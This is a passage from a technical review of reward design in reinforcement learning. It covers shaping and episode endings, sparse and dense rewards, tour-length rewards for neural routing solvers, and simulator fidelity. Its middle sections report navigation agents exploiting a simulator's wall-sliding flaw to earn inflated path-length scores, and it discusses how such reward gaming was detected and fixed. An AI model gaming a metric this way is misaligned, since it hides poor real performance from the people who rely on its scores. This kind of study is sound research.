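The remedy is to set the potential to zero in any state where an episode ends, even if it ends because of a time limit. In the crash example, the last move then cancels the 6 points of progress. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final shaping reward to zero instead, but that does not fix the fault, because the same misleading difference can arise one move before the end.

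Correct shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. Under a plain length reward, a van that crashed after 1 km got −1 and a van that delivered after 7 km got −7. Adding a potential equal to minus the remaining distance, with zero at both endings, changes the returns to 6 and 0, so the crash still scores 6 more than the delivery. If the designer had mistakenly left the crash site's potential at −6, both trips would have scored 0 and the crash would have lost its advantage. The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so the designer has to get the rules for ending an episode right first.

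### A constant −1 against a dense reward

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this advice with a simple reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal.

The dense reward used for comparison penalized the agent at every step by its current distance from the target. This kind of reward is common in robotics, but it is not potential-based and can change which route is best. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct shaping, which rewards the agent for the value of its current state, from potential-based shaping, which rewards it for improvement since the previous state.

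Penalizing a van for its remaining distance instead of its travel time can make a slower route score better. For example, a van 5 km from a customer might have two routes. One leads away to a bridge, so that the straight-line distance after each minute is 6, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 km. The other goes almost directly to the door but takes 12 minutes, including a seven-minute wait at a level crossing 1 km away. At −1 per minute, the bridge route scores higher, with a return of −9 against −12. If the penalty each minute is instead the remaining distance, the returns are −34 for the bridge route and −17 for the level crossing. The slower route now scores better because the van waits close to the customer. Adding potential-based shaping to the penalty per minute would raise both returns by the same 5 points, so the bridge route would stay ahead.

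Vasan and colleagues used a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target, in an easy version with a large target and a hard one with a small target. They trained 30 policies for each of three designs:

| Design | Reward | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Minus the distance to the target; +1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
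| Minimum time | −1 per step | On reaching the target almost at rest |

In the minimum-time design, when time ran out, the simulator moved the arm to a new position, kept the target where it was, subtracted a penalty for the reset and continued the episode. The agent therefore could not avoid the step penalty by failing quickly. With a reward of −1 per step, a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that timed out three times and then reached the target after 25 more steps got a total of −385.

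Learning was fastest with the guiding reward and slowest and most erratic with the constant −1. Once trained, however, the policies that learned from −1 reached the target about three times as fast as those trained on the guiding reward in the easy version of the task, and about twice as fast in the hard one. They also stayed in the target longer. When Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies by the guiding reward, the ones trained on −1 did about as well as the others on the easy task and better on the hard one.

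In that last result, the agents trained on the guiding reward must have learned a policy that wasn't the best one for it, because the best policy can't score lower on that reward than any other. At least part of their shortfall therefore came from the learning process, and would remain even if the guiding reward described the task perfectly. The designs also differed in more than the reward. Only the minimum-time agents had to stop at the target, and only their episodes ended on arrival. The experiment therefore supports the minimum-time design as a whole, but doesn't isolate the effect of the −1. It also didn't include a potential-based reward, which might have sped up learning without changing the best policy.

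### How often a beginner hits the target

The constant penalty can work only if the untrained agent sometimes reaches the target. Vasan and colleagues counted how often a randomly moving policy reached the target in 20,000 steps, and found that this count predicted how well training would go. The count depended partly on the time limit. A longer limit gives the agent more time to find the target, but can also leave it stuck in a useless position for longer before a reset. They drew a rule of thumb from their simulations that the random policy should reach the target at least 10 times in 20,000 steps.

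They then applied the rule to four real robots, two arms and two small wheeled machines, which had to find their targets from camera images. For one arm, random movements produced about 13 hits with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds and fewer than 8 with a limit of 30 seconds. With suitable limits, all four robots averaged between 11 and 19 hits and learned their tasks from scratch with a reward of −1 per step. The slowest needed about four and a half hours of robot experience. These results support the rule for tasks above the threshold but give little evidence about tasks below it, and five runs per robot is a small sample.

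Vasan and colleagues compared the constant −1 penalty with a dense reward only on the two robot arms, where the minimum-time policies were "marginally faster". This advantage was much smaller than in simulation, so the case for using the constant penalty on real machines rests more on its simplicity than on speed at the task.

Later work agrees that early success is important. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines the density of a reward as the share of possible moves that earn more than the usual amount, and argues that low density alone is not a reliable sign of a hard task. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an example with models that solve puzzles by generating video. When rewarded only for complete solutions, a model that already solved 66.1 per cent of mazes reached 72.9 per cent after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it went from 2.4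 to 2.5 per cent, because nearly every attempt failed and earned the same reward of zero. The remedy was to give partial credit for partly correct solutions.

### When a shaped reward still wins

Evidence on the quality of the final policy is mixed. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation and compared a dense reward with −1 per step, adding 100 for success in both cases. The agent trained with the constant penalty learned more slowly but reached the same final performance, so the comparison did not show the advantage that Vasan and colleagues had found. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) found that a dense reward helped. On two robot-arm tasks, an older learning method did much worse than a new one under a sparse reward. Training the older method on minus the distance to the target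 cut the gap by a factor of 3.6, even though the test still used the sparse reward.

A shaped reward is therefore easier to justify when random behaviour almost never succeeds, or when the designer can't run the extra training. Vasan and colleagues also demonstrated an alternative to shaping, in which training starts with a generous definition of arrival and gradually tightens it. Early successes are then common, and the reward stays at −1 per step.

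Some tasks also have no destination. *CycleRL* (2026) trains a bicycle controller with a constant positive reward for every step it stays upright, plus rewards for keeping to a commanded speed and heading. This works when the bicycle only has to keep riding. If it had to make a delivery, the controller could earn more reward by staying upright and never arriving, much as in 1998.

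## Tour length as the whole reward, from 2016

A program that builds tours avoids the bicycle's difficulty. If it can choose only places it hasn't visited yet, it completes a tour on every attempt, even before training, when its choices are random. It therefore needs no reward for progress or arrival, only one that ranks shorter tours above longer ones, and negative length does that.

Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, used negative tour length as the only reward for a neural network that solves the TSP. An earlier network had learned by copying tours from a conventional solver. Bello and colleagues argued that good example tours are hard to produce and that their quality limits what the network can learn, while a tour's length is easy to calculate. They tested both approaches on problems with 100 random points in a square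 with sides of length 1, where the shortest tours averaged 7.77. A network trained to copy a million optimal tours produced tours averaging 10.81, while one trained on length averaged 8.30. The difference may be partly due to their implementation, since their copying network did worse on smaller problems than the earlier network's published results.

### How the network builds a tour

The network receives the coordinates of all the places. At each step it gives every place a score $u$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^u$. Places already on the tour get a score of minus infinity, so their probability is zero. The program draws the next place from these probabilities and repeats this until every place is on the tour. The probability of a whole tour is the product of the probabilities of its choices.

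After training, the program can build a single tour by always choosing the most probable next place, which is called greedy decoding. It can also sample thousands of tours and keep the shortest, because measuring them takes almost no computation.

*Reinforcement Learning for Solving the Vehicle Routing Problem* (Nazari, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to a vehicle that returns to the depot whenever it needs to refill. The network also receives each customer's remaining demand, and the reward is minus the total distance driven. On problems with 50 and 100 customers, it found shorter routes than Google's open-source solver OR-Tools in about 61 per cent of cases.

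### One training step

Bello and colleagues trained their network with REINFORCE, a learning rule from 1992 that later solvers have kept. The program draws a tour $\tau$, measures its length $L(\tau)$ and sets the reward to $R(\tau) = -L(\tau)$. It then subtracts a baseline $b$, an estimate of the usual return on that problem. The difference is the tour's advantage. Finally, it changes the network's parameters in the direction

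$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla \log p(\tau)\big],$$

where $J$ is the average return, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the tour and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tours drawn from the policy. The term $\nabla \log p(\tau)$ is the direction that makes the tour more probable. A tour with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage becomes less so.

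For example, the four corners of a unit square have only three possible tours, if we ignore the starting point and direction of travel. One follows the sides and has length 4. The other two use both diagonals and have length $2 + 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.83. Suppose the policy is a softmax over three scores, one per tour, all starting at 0. Each tour then has a probability of one third, and the mean length is 4.55. With this mean as the baseline, the tour along the sides has an advantage of +0.55, and each of the other two has an advantage of −0.28.

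For this policy, the formula averaged over all three tours changes each score by the tour's probability times its advantage. With a learning rate of 1, the best tour's score rises to 0.18 and the other two fall to −0.09.

| Tour | Length | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D | 4.00 | +0.55 | 33% | 40% |
| A–B–D–C | 4.83 | −0.28 | 33% | 30% |
| A–C–B–D | 4.83 | −0.28 | 33% | 30% |

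The mean length is now lower, so a tour must be shorter to beat the baseline in the next update. After 13 updates, the best tour has a probability above 90 per cent. None of these updates required knowing which tour was the shortest possible.

With 100 places there are too many tours to give each its own score, so training instead adjusts the network parameters that produce the scores for individual places. These parameters are the same for every problem, so what the network learns on one also affects the next. Every choice in a tour gets the same advantage, even if only one of them was bad. When the program draws A–B–D–C, for example, the update makes the move from A to B less probable, although the best tour also contains it. Further draws correct this, because under the uniform policy half the tours that start with A to B are the best one, which gives the move an average advantage of +0.14.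 Starting with A to C always leads to a crossed tour, so that move averages −0.28.

### What to subtract

The baseline doesn't change the average update, because adding the same constant to every tour's reward changes the individual updates by amounts that average to zero. But it makes a large difference to an update based on a single draw. If the program draws the best tour of the square and uses no baseline, the reward is −4, and the update cuts that tour's probability from 33 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Draws of the other tours would eventually make up for this, since their rewards are even lower, but learning would be slow and erratic. With a baseline of −4.55, the same draw makes the best tour more probable.

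The simplest baseline is a running average of recent returns on all problems. Bello and colleagues point out that this can penalize good tours on problems where even the shortest tour is long. If recent tours average 8 and the shortest tour of a spread-out problem is 9, the update discourages that shortest tour. They therefore trained a critic, a second network that predicts the usual tour length for each problem.

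Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, replaced the critic with a baseline equal to the return of the tour that the best policy so far builds by greedy decoding on the same problem. A new tour has a positive advantage only if it is shorter than the baseline tour. At regular intervals, they tested the current policy against the baseline policy on 10,000 problems and replaced the baseline policy only if the improvement was statistically significant. On problems with 20 places, switching from a critic to this baseline cut the optimality gap, the percentage by which tours exceed the best known length, from 0.96 to 0.34 per cent with the same network.

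A random draw seldom beats a greedy tour, however, so most advantages are negative. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by building many tours of the same problem and subtracting their mean return, much as in the example of the square, so that the advantages always add up to zero. A TSP tour can start anywhere, so with 100 places the program builds 100 tours, one from each place. Kwon and colleagues trained Kool's network with both methods, and the gap at 100 places was 3.51 per cent with the greedy baseline and 1.07 per cent with theirs. Their method also learned from 100 times as many tours per problem. Because the computer built these tours in parallel, a round of training took only seven minutes instead of six.

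The table compares the three solvers on random problems with 100 places, each on its own test problems.

| Solver | Baseline | Gap with one greedy tour | Gap with the best of many tours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | Critic | 6.8% | 1.9% (128,000 tours) |
| Kool and colleagues | Greedy tour of the best policy so far | 4.5% | 2.3% (1,280 tours) |
| Kwon and colleagues | Mean of 100 tours | 1.1% | 0.14% (800 tours) |

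The 800 tours come from solving eight versions of each problem, such as its mirror image, from 100 starting points each. The length reward stayed the same, so the improvement came from better networks, baselines and searches. Both later baselines are still in use. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026) subtracts the mean of many tours, and *From Comparison to Selection* (Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the return of a greedy tour.

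### Paying at the end or edge by edge

These solvers receive one reward for the whole tour. Without discounting, a reward for each edge would give the same return, but a learning method that discounts can respond very differently to the two. *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (Dai, Khalil and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method, which builds a tour by insertion. The network picks a place, and a fixed rule inserts it wherever it lengthens the existing tour least. The reward for each step is minus the added length, and the discount factor for the TSP is only 0.1.

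A tour of the unit square is built one corner at a time, starting from A. Adding the opposite corner C first gives a round trip of 2.83, and B and D then add 0.59 each. Adding the neighbouring corner B first gives a round trip of 2, after which C adds 1.41 and D adds 0.59. Both orders end with the same tour of length 4, so both have an undiscounted return of −4. With γ = 0.1, the return is −2.89 if the far corner is added first and −2.15 if the near one is. Discounting favours adding the near corner first because that order postpones more of the added length.

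Kool and colleagues say that rewarding each step in this way encourages greedy behaviour. On larger problems, inserting near places first tends to give long tours. In their tests of simple rules on 100 random places, always inserting the nearest remaining place gave tours 21.8 per cent longer than the best, compared with 7.6 per cent for always inserting the farthest.

Dai and colleagues found that their network did better when they reversed the sign, so that adding more length gave a higher reward. Without discounting, this reward would favour the longest tour the program could build. With γ = 0.1, it mainly favours the place that adds the most length immediately, and Kool and colleagues point out that this leads the network to insert the farthest places first. The fixed insertion rule still puts each place where it adds the least length, so the finished tours are short. The reversed reward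 worked only with both this rule and the heavy discount. Dai and colleagues called the result counterintuitive and concluded that designing a good reward for such problems was still difficult.

### The empty route

A vehicle rewarded only for keeping its route short would score best by staying at the depot, so neural solvers rely on the rules of the environment to make it leave. In Nazari and colleagues' version, the episode ends only when the vehicle has met every customer's demand.

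That rule is not enough, because the policy could still choose the depot again and again without adding to the route's length. Kool and colleagues therefore forbid the depot as the first stop and forbid choosing it twice in a row. A customer must then follow every return to the depot, and each customer appears only once. A full vehicle can carry any single customer's order, so there is always a permitted choice. A problem with 100 customers therefore takes at most 200 choices, even if the policy is untrained.

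When visits are optional, the designer has to assign each one a value, which is unnecessary in the ordinary TSP because every visit is compulsory. Kool and colleagues trained the same network on two problems with optional visits. In the orienteering problem, each place has a prize and the tour has a maximum length. The reward is the total prize, so staying at the depot is the worst plan, whereas it would be the best if the reward were negative tour length. In the prize-collecting TSP, the aim is to minimize the tour length plus a penalty for every place left out, and the tour must also collect a minimum total prize.

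### One long route and one short one

Suppose two vans can serve a town's customers with routes of 18 km and 4 km, or with two routes of 12 km each. The totals are 22 km and 24 km, so a reward equal to the negative total length favours the first plan, in which one driver covers more than four times the distance of the other.

In Nazari and colleagues' problem, a single vehicle drives its routes one after another. At a constant speed, the total length then also determines when the last customer gets a delivery, apart from the final drive back to the depot. When two vans work at the same time, the longer route determines when the work is finished. The first plan saves 2 km of driving, but the second van's early return doesn't help the customers at the end of the 18 km route. Minimizing total length is therefore a good goal if fuel is the main cost, but a poor one if the aim is to finish early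 or share the work fairly.

One remedy is to minimise the longest route, which researchers call the min-max vehicle routing problem. The two plans then score −18 and −12. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) cites a learned method for this problem, *Learning to cross exchange to solve min-max vehicle routing problems*. REINFORCE needs only one number for the finished plan, so a designer can switch objectives by changing how that number is calculated. But the new objective doesn't penalise waste on the shorter routes. A plan with routes of 12 and 5 km scores no better than one with two routes of 12 km. Adding a small penalty for total length would break the tie.

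Another remedy is to keep total length as the objective but limit the length of each route. *Vision-Assisted Foundation Model for Solving Multi-Task Vehicle Routing Problems* (Gui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a limit in some of its problems "to ensure a balanced workload". A limit of 15 km rules out the 18 km route, but a limit of 20 km permits it, and the uneven plan again gets the higher reward. Even the 15 km limit prevents only the most uneven plans, since a plan with routes of 14 and 9 km would still score better than two routes of 12 km.

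### Averaging over large and small problems

Training also has to trade off performance on different problems. Suppose the best tour of one problem has length 20 and the policy's tour is 2 per cent longer, while the best tour of another has length 4 and the policy's tour is 10 per cent longer. Both tours are 0.4 longer than the best, so removing either excess raises the average return by the same amount.

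A company that runs both routes and pays by the kilometre should count 0.4 km the same on either one. But if the two tours belong to different customers of a routing service, the second customer has more reason to complain than the first.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove this weighting. If the square's sides double in length, the best tour stays the same, but its advantage doubles to +1.10, and one update raises its probability from 33 to 46 per cent instead of to 40. Dividing all rewards by one constant, as Dai and colleagues did with the largest number of places, makes every update smaller without changing how much one problem counts relative to another. To give equal percentage differences in length equal weight, a designer could divide each tour's length by that of a reference tour for the same problem. The greedy tour that Kool and colleagues already use as a baseline would be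 a suitable reference.

The weighting matters little in most experiments, because all the training problems have the same number of places in the same square and their best tours are similar in length. It matters more when training mixes sizes. The best tours average 3.84 for 20 random places and 7.76 for 100, so a tour that is 10 per cent too long on 20 places counts about as much as one that is 5 per cent too long on 100.

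### How the solvers compare in 2026

Conventional solvers are hard to beat on plain routing problems. In Kool and colleagues' tests, Concorde, an exact solver for the TSP, found the shortest tours for 10,000 problems of 100 places each in about three minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors. Kool and colleagues wanted a method that could learn to solve the many practical variants for which nobody has designed a good solver, rather than one that would beat Concorde.

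Yi and colleagues recently compared MixRoute with LKH3 on the TSP and on the VRP with limited vehicle capacity. LKH3 is a leading conventional solver that searches for good routes without proving them optimal. MixRoute keeps the POMO method but changes how the network rescales its internal values. In tests with 100 random places, its TSP tours were 0.54 per cent longer than LKH3's. POMO's gap in the same test was 0.88 per cent, much larger than the 0.14 per cent that Kwon and colleagues reported in 2020, so gaps from different papers are not directly comparable.

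On the VRP with 100 customers, MixRoute's routes were 1.03 per cent shorter than LKH3's. But Yi and colleagues limited LKH3 to 100 trials per problem, where Kool and colleagues had allowed 10,000. The result shows that MixRoute can beat LKH3 when LKH3 has little time to search. MixRoute was also faster, taking 2.3 seconds for each group of test problems, while LKH3 took 15.4. With time windows added, MixRoute's routes were 3.19 per cent longer than those of HGS, another conventional solver.

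Yi and colleagues use a harder test, CVRPLIB, a benchmark collection with 15 to 1,000 places per problem and varied layouts. MixRoute's routes were on average 7.94 per cent longer than the best known solutions and POMO's were 11.80 per cent longer, although both do well on problems like those they trained on. Some of the loss comes from how the places are arranged. With the size fixed at 100 places, MixRoute's TSP gap rose from 0.54 per cent when they were evenly scattered to 2.12 per cent when they were clustered.

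Lassoued and colleagues found that a policy also does worse on problems larger or smaller than those it was trained on, and that the two cases need different changes to the network. When a policy trained on 20 customers had to serve 100, adjusting how sharply the network focuses on individual places cut the extra gap by 1.41 percentage points. When a policy trained on large problems had to solve small ones, a better summary of the whole problem helped most, cutting the gap by about 0.9 points. Choosing the best version of the network for each pair of training and test sizes shortened routes by up to 3.2 per cent, with the reward still minus total length.

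## Short cuts that exist only in the model, from 2019

A solver that learns from tour length and a robot that trains in a simulator both get their route lengths from a program. If the program measures a route as shorter than it is, training pushes the policy towards that route. The best-documented case involves a small robot in a room full of cardboard boxes.

### Scoring arrival and length together

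In PointGoal navigation, an agent starts somewhere in a building it has never seen and must reach a point such as "5 m north, 10 m east". It has a camera and knows its own position and heading, but has no map. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a score for such tasks called success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \text{average over all test trips of}\quad S \cdot \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\ell}{p}\Big).$$

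Here $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path on a trip and $p$ is the length of the path the agent took. $S$ is 1 if the agent stops close enough to the goal and signals that it has finished, and 0 otherwise. An agent that reaches the goal in 10 m when the shortest path is 8 m scores 0.8 for that trip. If it does this on half its trips and fails on the rest, its SPL is 0.4. Unlike a plain length reward, SPL gives an agent nothing for staying at the start.

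*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) made SPL part of the reward. The agents trained in Habitat, a simulator in which they move through 3D scans of real buildings. An agent received 2.5 times its SPL at the end of a trip. At every step it also received a progress reward equal to the reduction in its walking distance to the goal, and lost 0.01. After 2.5 billion steps of training, the best agent failed on about one trip in 1,000, and its score was within 3 per cent of a perfect-map planner's.

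### Sliding along the walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether results like these would hold on a real robot. They used the DD-PPO method to train nine navigation models for 500 million steps each, one for every combination of three kinds of vision (a depth camera, a colour camera, and depth estimated from colour) and three simulator settings. They then put boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned it and loaded the scan into Habitat. Each model made the same five trips three times in each of three box arrangements, both in the replica and on a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot. Of the 810 runs, the half on the real robot took about 40 hours.

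When an agent walked into an obstacle, the Habitat simulator let it slide along the surface instead of stopping it. Many game engines do the same because it gives human players smoother control. To calculate SPL, Habitat measured the straight line between the agent's positions before and after each move, and near a corner that line could pass through the wall.

The agents learned to use this. They pressed against obstacles and slid round them, which the real robot can't do because it stops when its bumper touches something. Some of their measured paths were shorter than the shortest path a robot could drive. SPL never exceeds 1, so a path shorter than the optimum brings no extra reward, but a false short cut can make up for a real detour. If the shortest path is 10 m and sliding cuts an agent's measured path from 12 m to 10 m, its final reward rises from 2.08 to 2.5.

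The table gives each model's average SPL in the replica and on the robot. "Noise" is the amount of random error in the agent's movements during training.

| Vision | Training | Replica, sliding on | Replica, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Noise 0.5, no sliding | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth | Noise 1, no sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Depth | No noise, sliding | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
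| Estimated depth | Noise 0.5, no sliding | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | Noise 1, no sliding | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Estimated depth | No noise, sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour | Noise 0.5, no sliding | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour | Noise 1, no sliding | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Colour | No noise, sliding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Kadian and colleagues calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores across the nine models. It is 1 if plotting the scores against each other gives a rising straight line, and about 0 if the simulated score does not help predict the real one. Under the rules of the Habitat Challenge 2019, a public contest held entirely in simulation, the correlation was 0.603 for SPL and 0.18 for success. Nearly every model succeeded on almost all its simulated trips, while success on the robot varied widely.

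They then tried every combination of sliding on or off with eleven levels of movement noise. The best agreement came with sliding off and no noise, where the correlation was 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success. Of the 36 pairs of models, the number that the simulator ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five. The 2019 contest had no noise either, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

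Nine models in one room is a small sample, and Kadian and colleagues chose the setting using the same runs they used to judge it, so the agreement would probably be somewhat lower in another building. But the improvement is unlikely to be luck, because there is an obvious physical reason for the change to help.

Sliding inflated scores in simulation more than it hurt performance on the robot. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, yet the three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, against 0.55 for the other six, and one of the three was the best of the colour-camera models. Those three also trained without noise, so the table doesn't show the effect of sliding alone. Its effect is clearer in a second test, run in simulation on scans of larger and more cluttered buildings. Turning sliding off there lowered SPL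 by an average of 0.27 for the three models trained with it and 0.17 for the six trained without it.

### How later benchmarks responded

According to AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), the organisers switched sliding off for the next contest, removed the position sensor, made the agent wider and added noise to its movements and cameras. The winning team reached its goal on 28 per cent of trips, with an SPL of 0.21. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques* reports that a policy that had been near-perfect under the old conditions dropped to 0.3 per cent under the new ones. The change to sliding probably explains little of that fall, since the policy had relied on exact position readings.

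In *Out of the Box*, Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021) found the same exploit while preparing a robot for an office with desks, chairs and doorways. Their agent kept hitting obstacles in training even though its reward included a penalty for collisions. Presumably it gained more from sliding than the penalty took away. They changed the simulator rather than raising the penalty, so that an agent in contact with an obstacle could not move forward until it had turned. After this change, the agent became more cautious about collisions of any kind.

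Measurements can also be used to correct a simulator. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2020), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, kept sliding disabled and trained a small network to predict the difference between where the simulator puts the agent after a move and where it actually ends up. Combined with a second network that translates camera images, this method worked as well with 5,000 recorded moves as retraining the policy directly did with 585,000. At the robot's pace, collecting those moves would take 7 hours rather than 836. Because of the pandemic, however, the experiment used a noisier version of the simulator in place of the real world.

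SPL is still in use. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric, and *Mine Odyssey* (2026) applies it to agents in the game Minecraft. The Minecraft benchmark records an agent's position about once a second, so it can miss movement between samples. Training an agent on that score would not penalize detours short enough to go unrecorded.

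### Straight lines and roads

Anderson and colleagues had advised against measuring closeness to a goal in a straight line, because there may be a wall in between. But most neural routing solvers train on straight-line distances between random points, and *Beyond Solving* (2026) describes this as still the norm for benchmarks. Every training problem therefore already contains false short cuts, so the policy doesn't need to discover an exploit.

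Suppose one van serves each bank of a river. A new customer on the east bank lives 200 m straight across the water from a stop on the west van's route, and the east van passes 1 km from the customer's door. Measured in straight lines, the visit adds 0.4 km to the west van's route or 2 km to the east van's, so the solver assigns it to the west van. But if the only bridge is 3 km upstream, the west van has to drive 12.4 km there and back.

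One-way streets cause a different error. The trip from a bakery to a school may be 300 m, and the trip back 1.1 km. A straight line has the same length in both directions, so a solver that uses straight lines calculates the same length for a tour driven forwards or backwards. Travel times can differ by direction even where the distances don't, for example when traffic is heavy on one side of the road.

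In *RRNCO*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this. In each of 100 cities, they picked 1,000 points on the streets of a 3 km by 3 km square and used OSRM, the program behind the Korean tour, to calculate the driving distance and time between every pair in both directions. They used 80 cities for training and reserved the other 20 for testing. Their solver, also called RRNCO, uses these distances and times as well as the points' coordinates. MatNet, an earlier network, uses a table of distances. POMO uses only coordinates, and Son and colleagues tested it without retraining it on roads. The table shows how much longer each solver's tours of 100 places were than those of LKH3, the conventional solver.

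| Solver | Training distances | Cities seen in training | New cities | Clustered places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | Straight lines | 34.2% | 30.1% | 146.9% |
| MatNet | Artificial tables | 110.7% | 108.3% | 128.2% |
| MatNet | Real roads | 4.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| RRNCO | Artificial, with random differences by direction | 7.7% | 8.0% | 12.2% |
| RRNCO | Real roads | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

In the tests described earlier, POMO's gap on straight-line problems of this size was about 1 per cent or less. On roads it is about 34 per cent, and when the places are clustered its tours are more than twice as long as necessary. Some of the clustered result comes from the unfamiliar layout, which also hurts these solvers on straight-line problems. More training alone would not fix the rest, because the network receives only coordinates, which don't show whether there is a river between two points.

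POMO and RRNCO differ in both the information the network receives and the problems it trains on. The rows for MatNet and RRNCO isolate the effect of the training problems. With the network unchanged, training on real road data cut RRNCO's gap from 7.7 to 1.8 per cent and MatNet's from 110.7 to 4.0. A solver therefore needs both a table of road distances and training on realistic tables. The pattern is similar for vehicles with limited capacity, where POMO's routes were 23.2 per cent longer than the best known and RRNCO's 3.5 per cent. Adding time windows narrowed the difference, to 12.6 against 3.7 per cent, perhaps because the windows already determine much of the order of visits.

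A solver can also recover most of the loss if it checks true distances while it works. Irazusta Garmendia (2026), in *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer*, trained a policy called NICO that starts with a complete tour and improves it. Each move removes two edges, reverses the part of the tour between them and reconnects the ends. The program calculates the exact distance each possible move would save, and the network only adjusts the choice among the moves. If the program is given road distances, it still calculates the savings correctly, even if the network learned from straight-line distances.

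On Son and colleagues' road data with 100 places, the straight-line version of NICO produced tours 1.2 per cent longer than LKH3's. On straight-line problems, its tours were 0.14 per cent longer than the optimum. Brief further training on roads cut the gap with LKH3 to 0.4 per cent. The gap was larger on harder problems. With 200 clustered places, the straight-line version's tours were 4.2 per cent longer than LKH3's, worse than the 3.6 per cent from a simple rule that always takes the move with the largest saving. Training on roads reduced this to 0.8 per cent.

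However, these figures leave out one-way streets. Reversing part of a tour changes the length of every trip in it that is affected by a one-way street, which would make the calculated savings wrong. Irazusta Garmendia therefore replaced the two distances between each pair of places with their average. The trips between the bakery and the school would both count as 700 m, although neither is actually that long.

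Son and colleagues' tables are also simplified, because they list the same travel time for a trip at any hour. *KAYROS* (2026) presents benchmark problems on real road networks in which congestion slows traffic at certain times of day. The model always uses the path between two customers that is fastest on empty roads, so a vehicle stays in a jam that a real driver might leave at the next junction. Some trips therefore take longer in the model than they need to in reality, and a policy trained on it could learn to avoid customers at hours when they are easy to reach by another road.

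### What a better model can fix

Correcting the environment works well once the flaw is known. Turning off sliding took one setting and no change to the reward. But Kadian and colleagues found the flaw only because they compared the simulator with a robot, and adding realism without such a comparison can make the simulator's predictions worse. Their noise model came from measurements of the same type of robot, yet the simulator predicted real results best with that noise set to zero.

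Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found something similar with the four-legged robot Spot. They trained some policies in two detailed simulators that calculated the forces on each leg 240 times a second, and others in a crude simulator that moved the robot to its next position, or left it in place if it would have hit something. On the real robot, the policies from the crude simulator reached the goal on all 15 trips, while those from the detailed simulators reached it on 40 and about 67 per cent of trips. The crude simulator was much faster, so its policies got about ten times as much training, which accounts for part of the difference. Truong and colleagues attribute the rest to the other policies overfitting to errors in the detailed physics.

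Even in a perfect model, SPL measures only whether the agent reaches its goal and how short its path is. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL favours tight turns around obstacles even when a wider curve would be faster. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) notes that an agent can turn in place any number of times without lowering its score. SPL doesn't count collisions either. In Kadian and colleagues' tests, a robot could hit obstacles 40 times on one trip and still get full marks if its path was short enough. On its 15 successful trips, Spot came within 20 cm of an obstacle about three times per trip, and these near misses affected its SPL only through the length of its path.

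## The exchange rate between distance and harm, 2021 to 2026

When episodes can end early and the reward depends only on route length, a van gets a higher return for staying parked than for crashing, and a higher return for crashing than for arriving. On a 10 km trip, the return is 0 for staying parked, −5 for crashing halfway and −10 for arriving.

Designers usually fix this with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for crashing. Both are in the same units as the distance, so whoever picks them also decides how many extra kilometres count as much as a crash, often without realising it.

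### What a penalty of 100 buys

An arrival bonus of 20 is enough to put the three outcomes in the right order. Arriving now earns 20 − 10 = 10, staying parked 0 and crashing halfway −5. But a van that sets off may either arrive or crash. If it arrives with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, its average return is $10p - 5(1-p)$, which is above 0 whenever $p$ is above one third. A van that crashes on three trips out of five therefore still scores better by driving than by staying parked.

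A crash penalty of 100 lowers the return for a crash to −105. Driving and staying parked then score the same when

$$10p - 105(1-p) = 0, \qquad p = \frac{105}{115} \approx 0.913.$$

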